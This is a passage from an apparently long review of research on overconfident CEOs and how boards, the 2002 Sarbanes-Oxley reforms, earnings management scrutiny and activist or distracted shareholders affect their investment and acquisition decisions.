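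Kolasinski and Li point out that doing fewer deals still helps shareholders when the typical deal loses money. The test may also have been too weak to detect a better choice of deals, because the sample had only about 565 deals by overconfident CEOs and share prices move for many reasons around the time of an announcement.

### Board features with no measurable effect

The estimated effect of an independent majority alone was about four-fifths as large as for strong boards, but it was not statistically significant. The result therefore does not clearly support the stock exchange listing rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required independent majorities but did not limit board size. It does not rule out a useful effect either, because more than 80% of the company-years already had an independent majority, which left few without one for comparison.

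Kolasinski and Li found that having a non-executive chair made no detectable difference to how many acquisitions overconfident CEOs made. This seems to conflict with Hayward and Hambrick's finding that hubris raised premiums more when the CEO was also the chair, but they measured the price of deals that went ahead, while Kolasinski and Li measured whether the company made any. A separate chair might be able to bargain down the price of a deal but not stop it.

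In this test, having an institution with more than 5% of the shares did not measurably weaken the link between overconfidence and acquisitions either. The estimated link was slightly stronger at companies with such an investor. A large stake is a crude indicator of attention, however, because many institutions rarely challenge management. Takeover defences also made no measurable difference.

The CEO's share of the votes didn't either. This result offers little reassurance about founders who can outvote everyone else, because the average CEO in the sample held about 4% of the votes and the median only 1%.

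### What directors know

If directors struggle to pick out bad deals, better information might help. Xu (2024), in *Three Essays on Overconfidence*, tested whether directors get that information by sitting on other boards. A director who sits on several may have seen another company overpay or struggle to combine two workforces, and can use that experience to judge the next proposal.

Xu studied 10,454 acquisitions made by 2,160 companies from 2002 to 2018. He mapped which boards shared directors, then ranked each board by its connections, giving more weight to links with well-connected boards. Overconfident CEOs, whom he identified from their stock options, made more acquisitions than others, but the difference nearly disappeared at companies with the best-connected fifth of boards. Moving from the least to the most connected fifth cut overconfident CEOs' acquisitions by 14%. At the sample's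 average rate of 0.45 acquisitions a year, that is about one fewer acquisition every 16 years, similar in size to Kolasinski and Li's result.

Well-connected directors also appeared to restrain investment in buildings and equipment, though overconfident CEOs still spent more than their peers. When Xu identified overconfident CEOs by their money-losing share purchases instead of their options, the effect on acquisitions was in the same direction but only weakly significant (p = 0.08).

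Connections made more difference on boards with more women (p = 0.045). Xu attributes this to mixed boards discussing proposals more thoroughly and so making better use of what directors learn elsewhere. But this is not evidence that appointing women by itself restrains overconfident CEOs, because in the estimates for the least connected boards, a higher proportion of women went with a larger gap between overconfident CEOs and the rest. A pattern that depends on three characteristics at once is also easy to find by chance.

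Xu counted deals but didn't test whether the deals that companies didn't make would have been bad. He acknowledges that the same restraint could suppress some benefits of overconfidence, such as innovation.

Directors also depend on what people inside the company tell them, and overconfident CEOs may narrow that source of information. In *Leave It to Me*, a paper reported by Carrier Management (2026), Smith, Josefy and Greene found that overconfident CEOs delegated less responsibility for acquisitions. According to NC State, this reluctance grew with the acquirer's number of business segments, although a CEO with a more complicated company should have more to gain from other people's expertise.

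If the finance director and the heads of divisions have had little part in a deal, they can't give the board much of a second opinion. Outside directors would then have to question a CEO who is the deal's strongest supporter and almost the only person who knows it in detail. Smith left open whether deals turn out worse when the CEO keeps control of them, so the cost to shareholders remains unknown.

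### Dismissal and personal losses

A board that fails to stop bad acquisitions can still replace the CEO. According to Kolasinski and Li, a 2010 draft of *CEO Optimism and Forced Turnover* (Campbell and co-authors, published in 2011) found that overconfident CEOs were more likely to lose their jobs when the board was independent. This fits the prediction in Goel and Thakor's model that a good board fires CEOs whose overconfidence becomes excessive.

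But these may not be the CEOs who made the bad acquisitions. Campbell and co-authors' draft classed CEOs as overconfident if they kept options when the shares stood, on average, at double the exercise price, whether or not waiting paid off. Xu reports that 34.1% of the 3,352 CEOs in the 2011 study counted as overconfident, a far larger group than Kolasinski and Li identified. When Kolasinski and Li applied the draft's measure to acquisitions, they found that investors reacted better to deals by the CEOs it classed as overconfident. So the dismissals are good evidence that independent boards act against CEOs who fit this measure, but weaker evidence that they remove the ones who waste money on acquisitions.

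Boards also dismiss CEOs late. *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* (2023) predicts that overconfident CEOs will misread their company's decline and hurt its recovery, especially if they also chair the board. It predicts that replacing them should help. Researchers still disagree about whether companies generally do better after dismissing their CEOs.

Some overconfident CEOs seem to correct themselves after losing money on their own company's shares. Before such losses, the overconfident CEOs in Kolasinski and Li's full sample had 2.1 times the usual odds of making a diversifying acquisition. In the two years after, their odds were 0.4 times the usual. Investors also stopped reacting worse to their deals than to other CEOs' deals. CEOs whose share purchases had made money showed no similar change, so it can't simply be that owning more shares made CEOs more careful with the company's money.

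It is less certain that the losses taught the CEOs anything. A CEO loses money on these purchases when the company's shares do badly, and a company whose shares have done badly may have less to spend or a more watchful board. Kolasinski and Li adjusted for profits, cash and recent share performance, but they couldn't observe what directors were saying to the CEO.

CEOs appear to learn much less from acquisitions. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, found that investors reacted neutrally to CEOs' first deals and negatively to later ones. CEOs whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to acquire again, but their past success did not prevent losses on the next deal. They also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before the first. Billett and Qian think CEOs credit themselves for successes that were partly luck. A CEO has more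 possible excuses for a disappointing acquisition than for a loss on shares they chose to buy. If that is why personal losses have more effect, a board could ask for an honest review of the last acquisition before considering another.

### When waiting costs money

Delay may restrain an overconfident CEO, but it can also forfeit the benefits of a quick decision. Deregulation or a new technology can set off an acquisition wave, in which companies across an industry hurry to buy one another. Early buyers have the widest choice of targets, and later ones may pay more for what is left. Xu, Haleblian and colleagues (2026) found in *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* that overconfident CEOs moved earlier in these waves and earned higher returns.

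Xu's dissertation contains an earlier version of the study, with 625 deals in 28 industry waves. In that version, overconfident CEOs made their deals earlier than other CEOs by about 9% of a wave's length, or roughly six months in a six-year wave. Their announcement returns were 2.2 percentage points higher. Acting earlier explains only a small part of this difference, which was still 1.8 points after adjusting for each deal's timing.

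In the dissertation, overconfident CEOs' returns were no worse than other CEOs' among the roughly 13,300 deals outside waves, which doesn't fit the usual account of overconfidence. Xu identified these CEOs by the value of the options they held. Kolasinski and Li criticised a similar approach for ignoring whether holding the options proved profitable, and this flaw may explain why the returns looked no worse. But overconfident CEOs' advantage within waves also appeared when Xu used money-losing share purchases to identify them, so a poor measure can't easily explain that advantage.

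In the dissertation, a deal at the very start of a wave had a return 4.8 percentage points higher than one at the very end. If that advantage fades evenly over six years, a month's delay costs about 0.07 percentage points, or less than $3 million for a $4 billion company. A month of extra scrutiny would pay for itself if it gave the board a 5% chance of stopping a deal that would lose $60 million. The delay would cost more if most of the advantage disappeared in the first few months, or if a rival bought the only good target while the board waited.

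Directors also can't be sure at the start that they are in a wave, because Xu identified one only when acquisitions had at least doubled and then fallen back. A CEO can always claim that this is the moment to move quickly, and an overconfident one will probably believe it. The safer lesson is to study possible targets before anyone is in a hurry. There is some indirect support for this. In the 2026 paper, overconfident CEOs moved even faster and earned higher returns when they had earlier experience of large and related acquisitions. In the dissertation, however, acquisition experience in general slowed these CEOs down and reduced their advantage, so the kind of experience may matter.

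### Companies choose their boards

All these comparisons share the weakness that boards were not assigned at random. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* cites evidence that companies choose directors for their characteristics. CEOs often have a say in that choice, and boards choose the CEOs. A company with a strong board may therefore differ from others in ways that affect its acquisitions regardless of what its directors do.

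Kolasinski and Li argued that shareholders of acquisitive companies would want stronger boards most when the CEO was overconfident, which would hide a board's restraining effect rather than create a false one. They also adjusted for the company's complexity, age and profits and for the CEO's age, tenure and voting power, allowing each to change the effect of overconfidence. The estimated effect of a strong board hardly changed but became less precise, and in two of the twelve versions it was no longer significant even at the looser 10% level.

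They thought it very unlikely that anything else was responsible, since it would have to both weaken the effect of overconfidence and be more common where boards are strong. But the degree of a CEO's overconfidence is an obvious candidate. Their measure puts every CEO into one of two groups, so it can't distinguish mild cases from severe ones. A mildly overconfident CEO may tolerate independent directors, while one with no doubts may prefer loyal colleagues and have the influence to get them. Inattentive boards may also be more likely to appoint severely overconfident CEOs.

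Suppose that no board ever stops an acquisition, and that 100 mildly overconfident CEOs make acquisitions in 30% of years while 100 severely overconfident CEOs do so in 40%. Strong boards oversee 80 of the mild group but only 40 of the severe group.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Average chance of acquiring in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong board | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| Other board | 20 | 60 | 38% |

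Overconfident CEOs would then acquire less often under strong boards even though the boards did nothing, and the gap would be only slightly smaller than the one Kolasinski and Li found. Their comparison with justifiably confident CEOs can't rule out this explanation, because those CEOs aren't overconfident at all. It does help rule out explanations that apply to the whole company, such as a shortage of cash.

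Kolasinski and Li also considered the possibility that strong boards at acquisitive companies avoid hiring overconfident CEOs. They argued that this would still support their conclusion, because directors who recognise overconfidence in a candidate would also watch for it in a CEO. That is reasonable, but a company that already has an overconfident CEO needs a board that can restrain that person, which is a different ability from choosing a cautious CEO.

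Xu tried to avoid the problem by studying changes that a company does not control. Suppose one of its directors also sits on the board of a second company, which then recruits someone from the board of a third. The first company gains an indirect connection to the third without changing its own board. Overconfident CEOs made fewer acquisitions in years when their boards gained unusually many of these connections. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the company still chose the director who provided the link. Boards with growing networks may also be in industries that are changing in other ways.

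A more convincing test requires a rule that forces some companies but not others to change their boards, regardless of what their CEOs want.

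## A natural experiment: the US board reforms of 2002

Congress and the US stock exchanges created rules of this kind after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the exchanges then rewrote their listing rules. The two reforms are useful here because they had nothing to do with overconfident CEOs, and companies had to change their boards whatever their CEOs were like.

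In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) used the act and the listing rules, together called SOX, to test whether independent boards lead overconfident CEOs to make better decisions. They concluded that after SOX these CEOs invested less, took less risk, paid higher dividends and got better results from acquisitions. The detailed figures here come from their January 2014 working paper, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, and may differ from the published ones.

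### What companies had to change

The act itself set few rules for the board as a whole. It required every member of the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, to be independent. It also required executives to certify financial reports and managers to assess internal controls, restricted the other services that accounting firms could sell to companies they audited, and raised the penalties for fraud.

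The requirement for a majority of independent directors came from the stock exchanges. The SEC (2003), which regulates US securities markets, announced in November 2003 that it had approved their rules, under which most of a listed company's directors would have to meet a stricter definition of independence. Companies generally had to comply from their 2004 annual meetings, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ Revised Corporate Governance Standards* (2003). The New York exchange exempted controlled companies, as FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* explains, so its rule did not force a founder with most of the votes to accept an independent majority.

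Many companies already met the new standards. *Powerful CEOs and Corporate Governance* (Humphery-Jenner, Islam and colleagues) mentions Amazon and the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland, whose directors, after widespread criticism, agreed in 1996 to give outsiders a majority. Research cited in the paper found that the proportion of independent directors hardly changed at companies that already complied. At the others it rose by 45% on average, which would take a board from 40% independent to 58%.

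Both groups went through the same recession and faced the same new rules on audits and certification, but only one had to bring in new directors. If independent directors restrain overconfident CEOs, those CEOs should have changed their behaviour mainly at the companies that had to reshape their boards.

### The regression

The working paper covers about 22,000 company-years from 1992 to 2012. It scores each CEO's confidence by taking the options he or she could have cashed in but kept and dividing the average gain per option by the share price. If a company's shares trade at $50, a CEO whose options allow buying at $35 has a gain of $15 per option and a score of 0.3, while one whose options allow buying at $20 has a score of 0.6. The average score was 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.28, so a difference of 0.3 is large but not unusual.

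Banerjee and colleagues then estimated this equation for company i in year t:

Investment(i, t+1) = α + β₁ SOX(t) + β₂ Confidence(i, t) + β₃ [SOX(t) × Confidence(i, t)] + controls + industry effect + year effect + error

Investment means spending on buildings and equipment in the following year. SOX is 0 up to 2001 and 1 from 2002 onwards. The controls include the company's size, debt, profits and share returns, and the CEO's age, tenure and ownership stake. The industry effect limits the comparison to companies in the same industry, and the year effect removes anything that changed investment equally at all companies.

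The interaction term, in square brackets, is zero before 2002. One extra point of confidence therefore goes with β₂ of extra investment before 2002 and β₂ + β₃ from 2002 on. If SOX restrained confident CEOs more than others, β₃ should be negative.

The estimate for β₂ was 1.883 and for β₃ −1.401, which leaves about 0.48 after SOX. The working paper measures investment as a percentage of the company's assets, so these numbers are also percentages of assets. For a CEO who scores 0.3 higher than another, they imply the following differences in investment.

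| | Before SOX | After SOX |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment per point of confidence | 1.88% of assets | 0.48% of assets |
| Extra investment by a CEO who scores 0.3 higher | 0.56% of assets | 0.14% of assets |
| The same, with $1 billion in assets | $5.6 million a year | $1.4 million a year |

About three-quarters of the extra investment disappeared. The fall was 63% when each company was compared with itself over time instead of with its industry. Both results are statistically significant. The equation also adjusts for the company's earlier investment, so the dollar amounts are what a confident CEO added in a single year, and they would build up over a long tenure.

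The amount of investment associated with a given level of CEO confidence changed after SOX, but this does not mean that CEOs became less confident. Their average overconfidence score was 0.30 in 2001 and 0.36 in 2004, although Ross (2016), in a digest of the study for investment professionals, wrote that overconfidence declined after SOX.

### Risk, dividends and value

Lower investment helps shareholders only if the company gave up bad projects, so Banerjee and colleagues looked at several other outcomes, again comparing each company with itself over time.

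Companies with confident CEOs had riskier shares, and SOX narrowed the difference. Before SOX, when the whole market moved by 10%, a company's shares moved about 0.8 percentage points further if its CEO scored 0.3 higher on confidence. After SOX, they moved 0.25 points further. Share price swings unrelated to the market also became smaller. Both results concern risk to investors, and a company's shares can be steady while its products endanger other people.

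Confident CEOs paid lower dividends before SOX, which fits their reluctance to part with cash they could invest. At a company with $1 billion in assets, a CEO scoring 0.3 higher on confidence paid about $700,000 a year less than other CEOs before SOX and slightly more afterwards. A cut in US dividend taxes around the same time may explain some of this change.

The evidence on value is more mixed. For a company with $1 billion in assets, a CEO score 0.3 higher was associated with a stock market value about $28 million higher before SOX and $72 million higher afterwards. The $44 million increase is about 3% of an average company's value. But in the comparison within industries, rather than over time, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Operating profits improved more consistently, by about $6 million a year in the comparison over time and $3 million in the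 one within industries.

Before SOX, spending on research and development also added less to a company's market value when the CEO was confident, as did spending on buildings and equipment. Afterwards there was no measurable difference. This is consistent with boards having started to turn down the weakest projects, but investors may instead have come to think more highly of the spending after the boom ended.

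For acquisitions, the working paper uses 5,262 deals. Investors' reactions in the 21 days around the announcement did not measurably change after SOX, much as Kolasinski and Li found no sign that strong boards improved those reactions. Returns improved somewhat over a longer period, from 42 days before the announcement to 125 days after it. Deals by a CEO who scored 0.3 higher returned about 8 percentage points less than other deals before SOX, and about 4 points less afterwards. That change just misses the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.056), and the evidence for it is weaker when the most confident quarter of CEOs is compared with the rest (p = 0.18). These returns are a rough guide, because many other things can move a share price over several months. Profits in the year after a deal improved more clearly.

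Banerjee and colleagues show that companies with confident CEOs gained relative to others. This does not show that SOX made companies as a whole more valuable, because the comparison leaves out costs that fell on all companies alike. The act imposed compliance costs, especially on small companies. In their working paper, Banerjee and colleagues also warn that heavier restrictions could do harm by holding confident CEOs back too much.

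### Companies that already complied

The main equation compares confident CEOs with less confident ones, before and after 2002. Banerjee and colleagues used a separate test, not this equation, to compare companies that had to change their boards with companies that didn't.

The researchers looked at companies that had met the new standards in every year from 1998 to 2001, which excluded any that complied only after Congress began debating reform. They defined compliance in several ways, such as having an independent majority on the board, a fully independent audit committee, or both. CEOs at these companies were about as confident as CEOs at other companies, with an average score of 0.29 against 0.31. In almost every case, the change after SOX was not statistically significant. The published study reports no changes at companies that already complied.

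The working paper's own estimates are less clear-cut. The next table shows how much each outcome changed after SOX for the most confident quarter of CEOs, relative to other CEOs.

| Outcome | All companies | Companies that already had an independent majority |
|---|---|---|
| Investment (% of assets) | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Market risk (beta) | −0.106 | −0.038 |
| Company-specific share price risk | −3.8% | −3.7% |
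| Operating profit (% of assets) | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Market value per dollar of assets | +$0.070 | +$0.066 |
| Dividends (% of assets) | +0.15 | +0.11 |

All the estimates in the middle column are significant at the 5% level, while only the dividend estimate is significant in the right-hand column. But the right-hand column has less than a quarter as many company-years, and a smaller sample can make the same effect statistically insignificant. The estimated gain in market value was almost identical at companies whose boards already had an independent majority. If new directors had produced that gain, it should have been close to zero at those companies.

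Investment and market risk fit the explanation better, because the estimated changes at companies that already complied were less than half as large. But the margin of error for investment, roughly −0.8 to +0.6, includes the full −0.35. Among companies that met both the board and the audit committee standards, the estimated gain in market value shrinks to $0.020, which is closer to what the explanation requires, but that sample is even smaller.

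A stronger test would directly estimate the difference between the two kinds of company. Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2015 study, note that its main tests did not explicitly account for governance differences before SOX. The study therefore reasonably supports the idea that the reforms restrained investment and risk-taking by confident CEOs. It offers much less support for the idea that independent directors, rather than something else in those years, made their companies more valuable.

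### The end of the boom and the rest of the act

The obvious alternative explanation is the collapse of technology shares that began in 2000. If a company's shares had soared, its CEO would have held very valuable options and so counted as confident under the measure. The high share price would also have encouraged the company to invest. When the price fell, the company would have cut investment with or without new directors.

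The confidence score moves with share prices. If the shares in the earlier example fall from $50 to $40, the score of the CEO who can buy at $35 drops from 0.3 to 0.125, even though the CEO has done nothing. The average score fell from 0.30 in 2001 to 0.22 in 2002, then rose to 0.32 in 2003. These changes probably reflect share prices more than CEOs' confidence.

To address this, Banerjee and colleagues ranked CEOs against others in the same year, so that a general fall in the market would not change who counted as most confident. Their results also held when they excluded technology companies, the years 2000 and 2001, or companies that changed CEO around 2002. The least confident quarter of CEOs showed no similar fall in investment or risk. These checks make it unlikely that a few failed internet companies produced the result. A slower change in which kinds of company had the best-performing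 shares is harder to rule out, because those companies' CEOs would rank highest in any year.

The timing also raises doubts about whether independent majorities caused the effect. The study counts everything from 2002 as after the reform, though most companies did not have to meet the exchanges' majority rule until 2004. If independent majorities were responsible, including those early years should understate their effect. Yet the results also held in a sample limited to 1999 to 2003, which barely reaches the deadline. Some boards changed early, but any effect in those years that their changes don't explain points to other parts of the act or to the end of the boom.

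Those other parts are a plausible cause. Goel and Thakor's model predicted that certification of accounts would reduce investment. A CEO who could go to prison for a false statement might also check the figures more carefully, regardless of who sat on the board. Companies that already had independent boards faced these rules too, so changes at those companies should show the effect of the rules alone, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell how large it was.

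Which part of SOX worked may not matter much to shareholders, but it matters to anyone designing a board. If the benefit came from certification and audits, adding independent directors alone might achieve little.

### Does keeping options show overconfidence?

Kolasinski and Li's doubts about the option-based measure used by Campbell and co-authors also apply here. Investors reacted better to deals by CEOs who counted as overconfident under that measure, which suggests that it does not work for acquisitions.

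Banerjee and colleagues' score closely resembles that measure, which required the share price to be double the exercise price. If an option allows buying at $25 and the shares trade at $50, the gain is half the share price, so the score is 0.5. In the working paper's full sample, the most confident quarter of scores began at 0.496. Neither measure accounts for whether waiting to exercise paid off. Kolasinski and Li point out that in Malmendier and Tate's data, keeping options was associated with more acquisitions only when waiting had lost the CEO money.

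If the score partly identified CEOs with good prospects, their companies should be more valuable and their acquisitions should do well. Banerjee and colleagues defend the score on these grounds. Before SOX, they found little or no link between confidence and company value, and confident CEOs' acquisitions did worse over the following months. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they don't explain why the similar measure gave the opposite result for announcement returns.

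Their other defence is that they repeated some of the tests with a measure based on press coverage, much like Malmendier and Tate's. Before SOX, CEOs whom the press described as more confident ran less valuable companies, and this gap disappeared afterwards. Their companies' growth and market risk also fell. The fall in investment was not statistically significant on this measure (p = 0.17).

This is useful evidence because the press and option measures have different faults. But the press data covered only 2000, 2004 and 2006, and Banerjee and colleagues filled in the years between. They had no press coverage from 2002, the year the reform began. These tests also left out year effects, which makes it harder to separate the effect of SOX from the recovery after the crash.

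CEOs who keep their options may also be worse at the job. In a 2021 draft of their study of executive assessments, Kaplan and colleagues found that the standard option measure was related both to traits of overconfident people and to lower ability. An independent board could help in either case, but directors might do better to replace a less able CEO than to question each project.

### Better results or better-looking accounts

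Profits are good evidence of better decisions only if the company calculated them honestly. *CEO Overconfidence and Earnings Management During Shifting Regulatory Regimes* (Hsieh, Bedard and Johnstone, 2014) examined whether overconfident CEOs made their companies' profits look better than they were, which accountants call earnings management. It used data from 1991 to 2009 and classed CEOs as overconfident if they had at least twice held options when the share price was more than 67% above the exercise price.

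A company can manage its earnings through accruals, the parts of profit that depend on estimates instead of cash. Suppose it expects customers to leave $10 million of bills unpaid. If it lowers that estimate to $4 million, it reports $6 million more profit without receiving any more money. A company can also manage earnings by changing its operations, for example by postponing advertising or maintenance until next year.

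After SOX, companies with overconfident CEOs were more likely than others to use accruals to raise their reported profits. They also had unusually low discretionary spending. Before SOX, these companies were more likely than others to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, but afterwards they were not.

Johnstone concluded in *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) that at least some of the improvement in operating performance that Banerjee and colleagues found came from actions that do not build long-term value. This is plausible because the improvement was about $6 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets, no more than the change in the estimate of unpaid bills in the example.

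But accruals are unlikely to explain all of it. If the customers don't pay, the company eventually has to record the loss, which lowers later profits by $6 million. A company can keep profits high this way for a while, but it needs a new adjustment each time an old one reverses, and Banerjee and colleagues' figures are averages over about ten years.

Cuts in spending are harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues found that selling and administrative costs fell after SOX at companies with confident CEOs, and took this as a sign of restraint. Hsieh and colleagues' results suggest that some of the cuts may have been made to improve the year's reported profits. A cut in advertising, for example, could reflect either motive, depending on whether the advertising was worth the money.

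Banerjee and colleagues' working paper also reports better scores on Standard & Poor's earnings quality rating. This only partly answers the objection, because the rating rewards steady growth in earnings and dividends, and companies can manage their earnings to look steady. Market value is a better check, since investors can discount profits they don't trust. But on that measure, companies that already complied showed almost the same gain as the full sample.

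Earnings management also does not prove that these CEOs were dishonest, because a CEO who expects an excellent year may sincerely believe that nearly all customers will pay. Independent directors on an audit committee can challenge that estimate more easily than a forecast for an acquisition, because they can compare the estimate with last year's unpaid bills.

### Later studies and other countries

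Humphery-Jenner and colleagues' study of powerful CEOs comes closer to the direct comparison that the 2015 study lacked. It focuses on companies that did not comply before SOX and compares those with powerful CEOs to the rest. After the reforms, the companies with powerful CEOs spent less on buildings and equipment and more on research, obtained more valuable patents and made better acquisitions. Companies that had already complied showed no consistent change. The results were similar when the researchers left out highly overconfident CEOs.

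That last check means the study is not a replication of the finding about overconfidence. A powerful CEO may waste money knowingly, so the improvement could come from solving an agency problem. But the study does suggest that forcing companies to appoint independent directors changed what some dominant CEOs did. It also describes conflicting research on whether SOX helped innovation. One study found that companies took fewer risks and cut research spending after the act. Another found that independent boards left research spending unchanged but improved the results of that research, and a third found that intense monitoring reduced innovation.

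Any benefit from independent directors may depend on their sex. Banerjee, Masulis and Upadhyay (2024), in *Counterbalancing Overconfidence*, studied US companies from 1998 to 2018. Where the CEO was overconfident, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of board seats held by independent women, or about one director, was associated with a 2.9% higher market value. They found no such benefit from independent men. On a strict reading, this counts against the 2002 rules, which required independent directors but did not require any of them to be women.

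Investors' reactions to 7,813 appointments suggest a smaller difference between men and women. The five-day announcement return averaged 1.4% when a company with an overconfident CEO appointed an independent woman, and 0.3% when other companies did so. For independent men, the figures were 1.1% and 0.1%. Investors seem to have welcomed both much more when the CEO was overconfident. This supports the idea that such companies gain from independent directors, although companies choose when to appoint them and may do so when other things are also improving.

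Before SOX, the benefit of appointing independent women was clear only at companies whose nominating committees were independent of the CEO. A CEO who helps choose the directors may prefer people who meet the formal definition of independence but will not object. To address this, the 2003 listing rules gave independent directors oversight of nominations.

Other countries have also reformed corporate boards, at different times, so studies that combine several countries' reforms depend less on whatever else happened in the United States in 2002. According to *Board Governance and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, companies' investment responded more closely to their share prices after such reforms. This is relevant because an overconfident CEO tends to treat a low share price as the market's mistake. A board that takes the price seriously might ask what investors have noticed that the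 CEO has missed.

Dong, Marcato and Zheng, in *Worldwide board reforms and cross-border M&A flows*, found that cross-border acquisitions increased significantly after reforms in either the buyer's or the target's country, so the reforms did not simply make companies more cautious. Better governance might make foreign companies safer to buy, or give shareholders enough trust in their own board to support a purchase abroad. Both international studies cover companies in general, so they do not show whether overconfident CEOs abroad behaved differently after their boards changed. Repeating Banerjee and colleagues' test outside the United States, as Ross suggested, would show this.

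## Investor pressure: activists, inattentive funds and lawsuits

Directors answer to shareholders, so a board may stand up to a CEO more readily when shareholders are paying attention. Shareholders can also pressure the CEO directly. Most research on this pressure covers CEOs in general, but *The impact of shareholder intervention on overinvestment of free cash flow* (Kwon, Ahn and Kim, 2021) examines overconfident ones.

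Kwon and colleagues used data on US companies from 1996 to 2014 to study how companies used free cash flow, the money left after covering running costs and maintaining existing assets. Malmendier and Tate's model predicts that overconfident CEOs are most likely to make bad investments when they have plenty of it. Kwon and colleagues found that when shareholders seemed more likely to intervene, companies overinvested less and their investment depended less on their free cash flow. These effects were stronger under overconfident CEOs.

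The threat of investor action can lead a CEO to drop a project they still sincerely believe in, if they expect that investors will dislike it and might act on that. In Tetlock's experiments, people who knew the views of the person they had to answer to shifted their stated opinions toward those views. A CEO who knows what the largest shareholders think may do the same.

### Putting a price on votes

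Kwon and colleagues used two indicators of the threat. One was hedge fund activism, in which a fund buys a stake in a company and campaigns for changes such as new directors or the sale of a division. The other was the voting premium, the extra amount investors pay for a share because it carries a vote. Investors should pay more for votes when they expect a vote to change something, so the premium can reveal a threat at a company no activist has yet approached.

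Kalay, Karakas and Pant (2011), in *The Market Value of Corporate Votes*, worked out how to measure the premium from option prices. An investor can build a synthetic share, which has the same financial value as a real one but no vote, in three steps:

1. Buy an option to purchase the share for $50 in three months. Say this costs $3.10.
2. Sell someone else the right to make the investor buy the share for $50 on the same date. This brings in $2.70.
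3. Set aside $49.40, which grows with interest to $50 by that date.

Whether the share price rises or falls, the investor ends up paying $50 for the share. The total cost today is $3.10 − $2.70 + $49.40, or $49.80. If a real share costs $50 and pays no dividend in those three months, the extra 20 cents is the price of holding the vote for that time, equal to 0.4% of the share price, or 1.6% a year. Kalay and colleagues estimated an average of 1.58% a year for US companies between 1996 and 2007. The premium rose around mergers, hedge fund activism and shareholder meetings with close votes, as one would expect if it reflects contests over control.

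However, a high premium may also be a sign of bad management. In *Staggered Boards and the Value of Voting Rights*, Karakas and Mohseni (2021) found a higher premium at companies with staggered boards, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year and so need longer to replace the board. The premium fell after court rulings made staggered boards less effective. Karakas and Mohseni attribute the premium to managers' private benefits and the inefficiency that accompanies them. If so, companies with a high premium should waste more money, yet Kwon and colleagues found that they overinvested less. The threat of intervention may outweigh the bad management, but it is hard to be sure what a 2% premium means at a given company.

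### Do activists improve the companies they target?

Activism is easier to observe than a threat, but activists choose their targets, so a fund might pick a company that was about to cut its spending anyway. Kwon and colleagues partly addressed this by combining matching with a difference-in-differences comparison. This method generally pairs each affected company with a similar unaffected one, then compares how much each changes.

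Suppose a company with an overconfident CEO overinvests by 5% of its assets before an activist arrives and by 2% afterwards. A similar company without an activist goes from 5% to 4% over the same years. That one-point fall probably reflects the economy or the industry, so the activist gets credit for only two of the first company's three points. If the same calculation gives half a point for companies whose CEOs aren't overconfident, activism has done more to restrain the overconfident ones. These numbers are invented, but Kwon and colleagues report this pattern.

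Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. Schiereck, who analysed major activist investments in S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2017, found that activists preferred companies whose leaders, especially chief financial officers, were not overconfident. He thinks activists want people who will negotiate openly. If so, the overconfident CEOs they target may be easier to persuade than other overconfident CEOs, and activism could have a smaller effect on those others than the matched comparison suggests. Activists may also avoid the companies where shareholders most need them.

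By contrast, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business describes activists as wary of CEOs with "agentic", or self-focused, values, whom they suspect of squandering the company's resources or even of fraud. The two accounts are compatible if activists are looking for selfishness rather than overconfidence, since a CEO can have either trait without the other.

Cutting investment may also fail to improve a company. Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, compared targeted companies with similar ones and found no evidence that activism improved operating performance or brought significant long-term returns. Activism raised payouts to shareholders and reduced investment, and employment at the targeted companies fell significantly. Much earlier work had found gains, so the question is still open. But if Baker is right about the typical campaign, activists cut good projects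 along with bad ones, or cut projects that made little difference. Kwon and colleagues' result would still make sense, because an overconfident CEO has more bad projects to cut.

The employees who lost their jobs count as outsiders here, because an activist who restrains an overconfident CEO acts for the shareholders and may harm other people in doing so.

### What happens when funds look away

Most institutional investors never run an activist campaign. They hold shares in hundreds of companies, read the accounts, ask questions and vote. Researchers can't tell whether this ordinary attention makes a difference just by comparing closely watched companies with neglected ones, because investors may watch a company more closely when it is in trouble.

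Kempf, Manconi and Spalt found a way around this in *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions* (2014, published in final form in 2017). They looked for times when dramatic events in a different industry drew a fund's attention there. Chicago Booth, the business school where Kempf worked, gives technology during the dot-com bubble and banks during the 2007–10 financial crisis as examples.

As a simplified example of the method, suppose two similar banks have different main institutional shareholders. The first bank's is Fund A, which has 40% of its portfolio in drug companies. The second bank's is Fund B, which has 5% in drug companies.

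| | Weight of Fund A | Weight of Fund B | Distraction when drug shares soar or crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33% |
| Second bank | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% |

In simplified form, a company's distraction score is D = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is investor i's importance among the company's institutional shareholders and sᵢ is the share of that investor's portfolio in other industries with extreme returns. When drug shares have extreme returns, a bank whose institutional investors hold many of them has a higher score than a second bank whose investors hold few, even if nothing has changed in banking. If the first bank's managers behave differently from the second's over the next few months, the likely reason is that fewer people are watching them. The comparison could still mislead if the first bank also lent heavily to drug companies, or if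 funds with many drug shares tended to choose a particular kind of bank.

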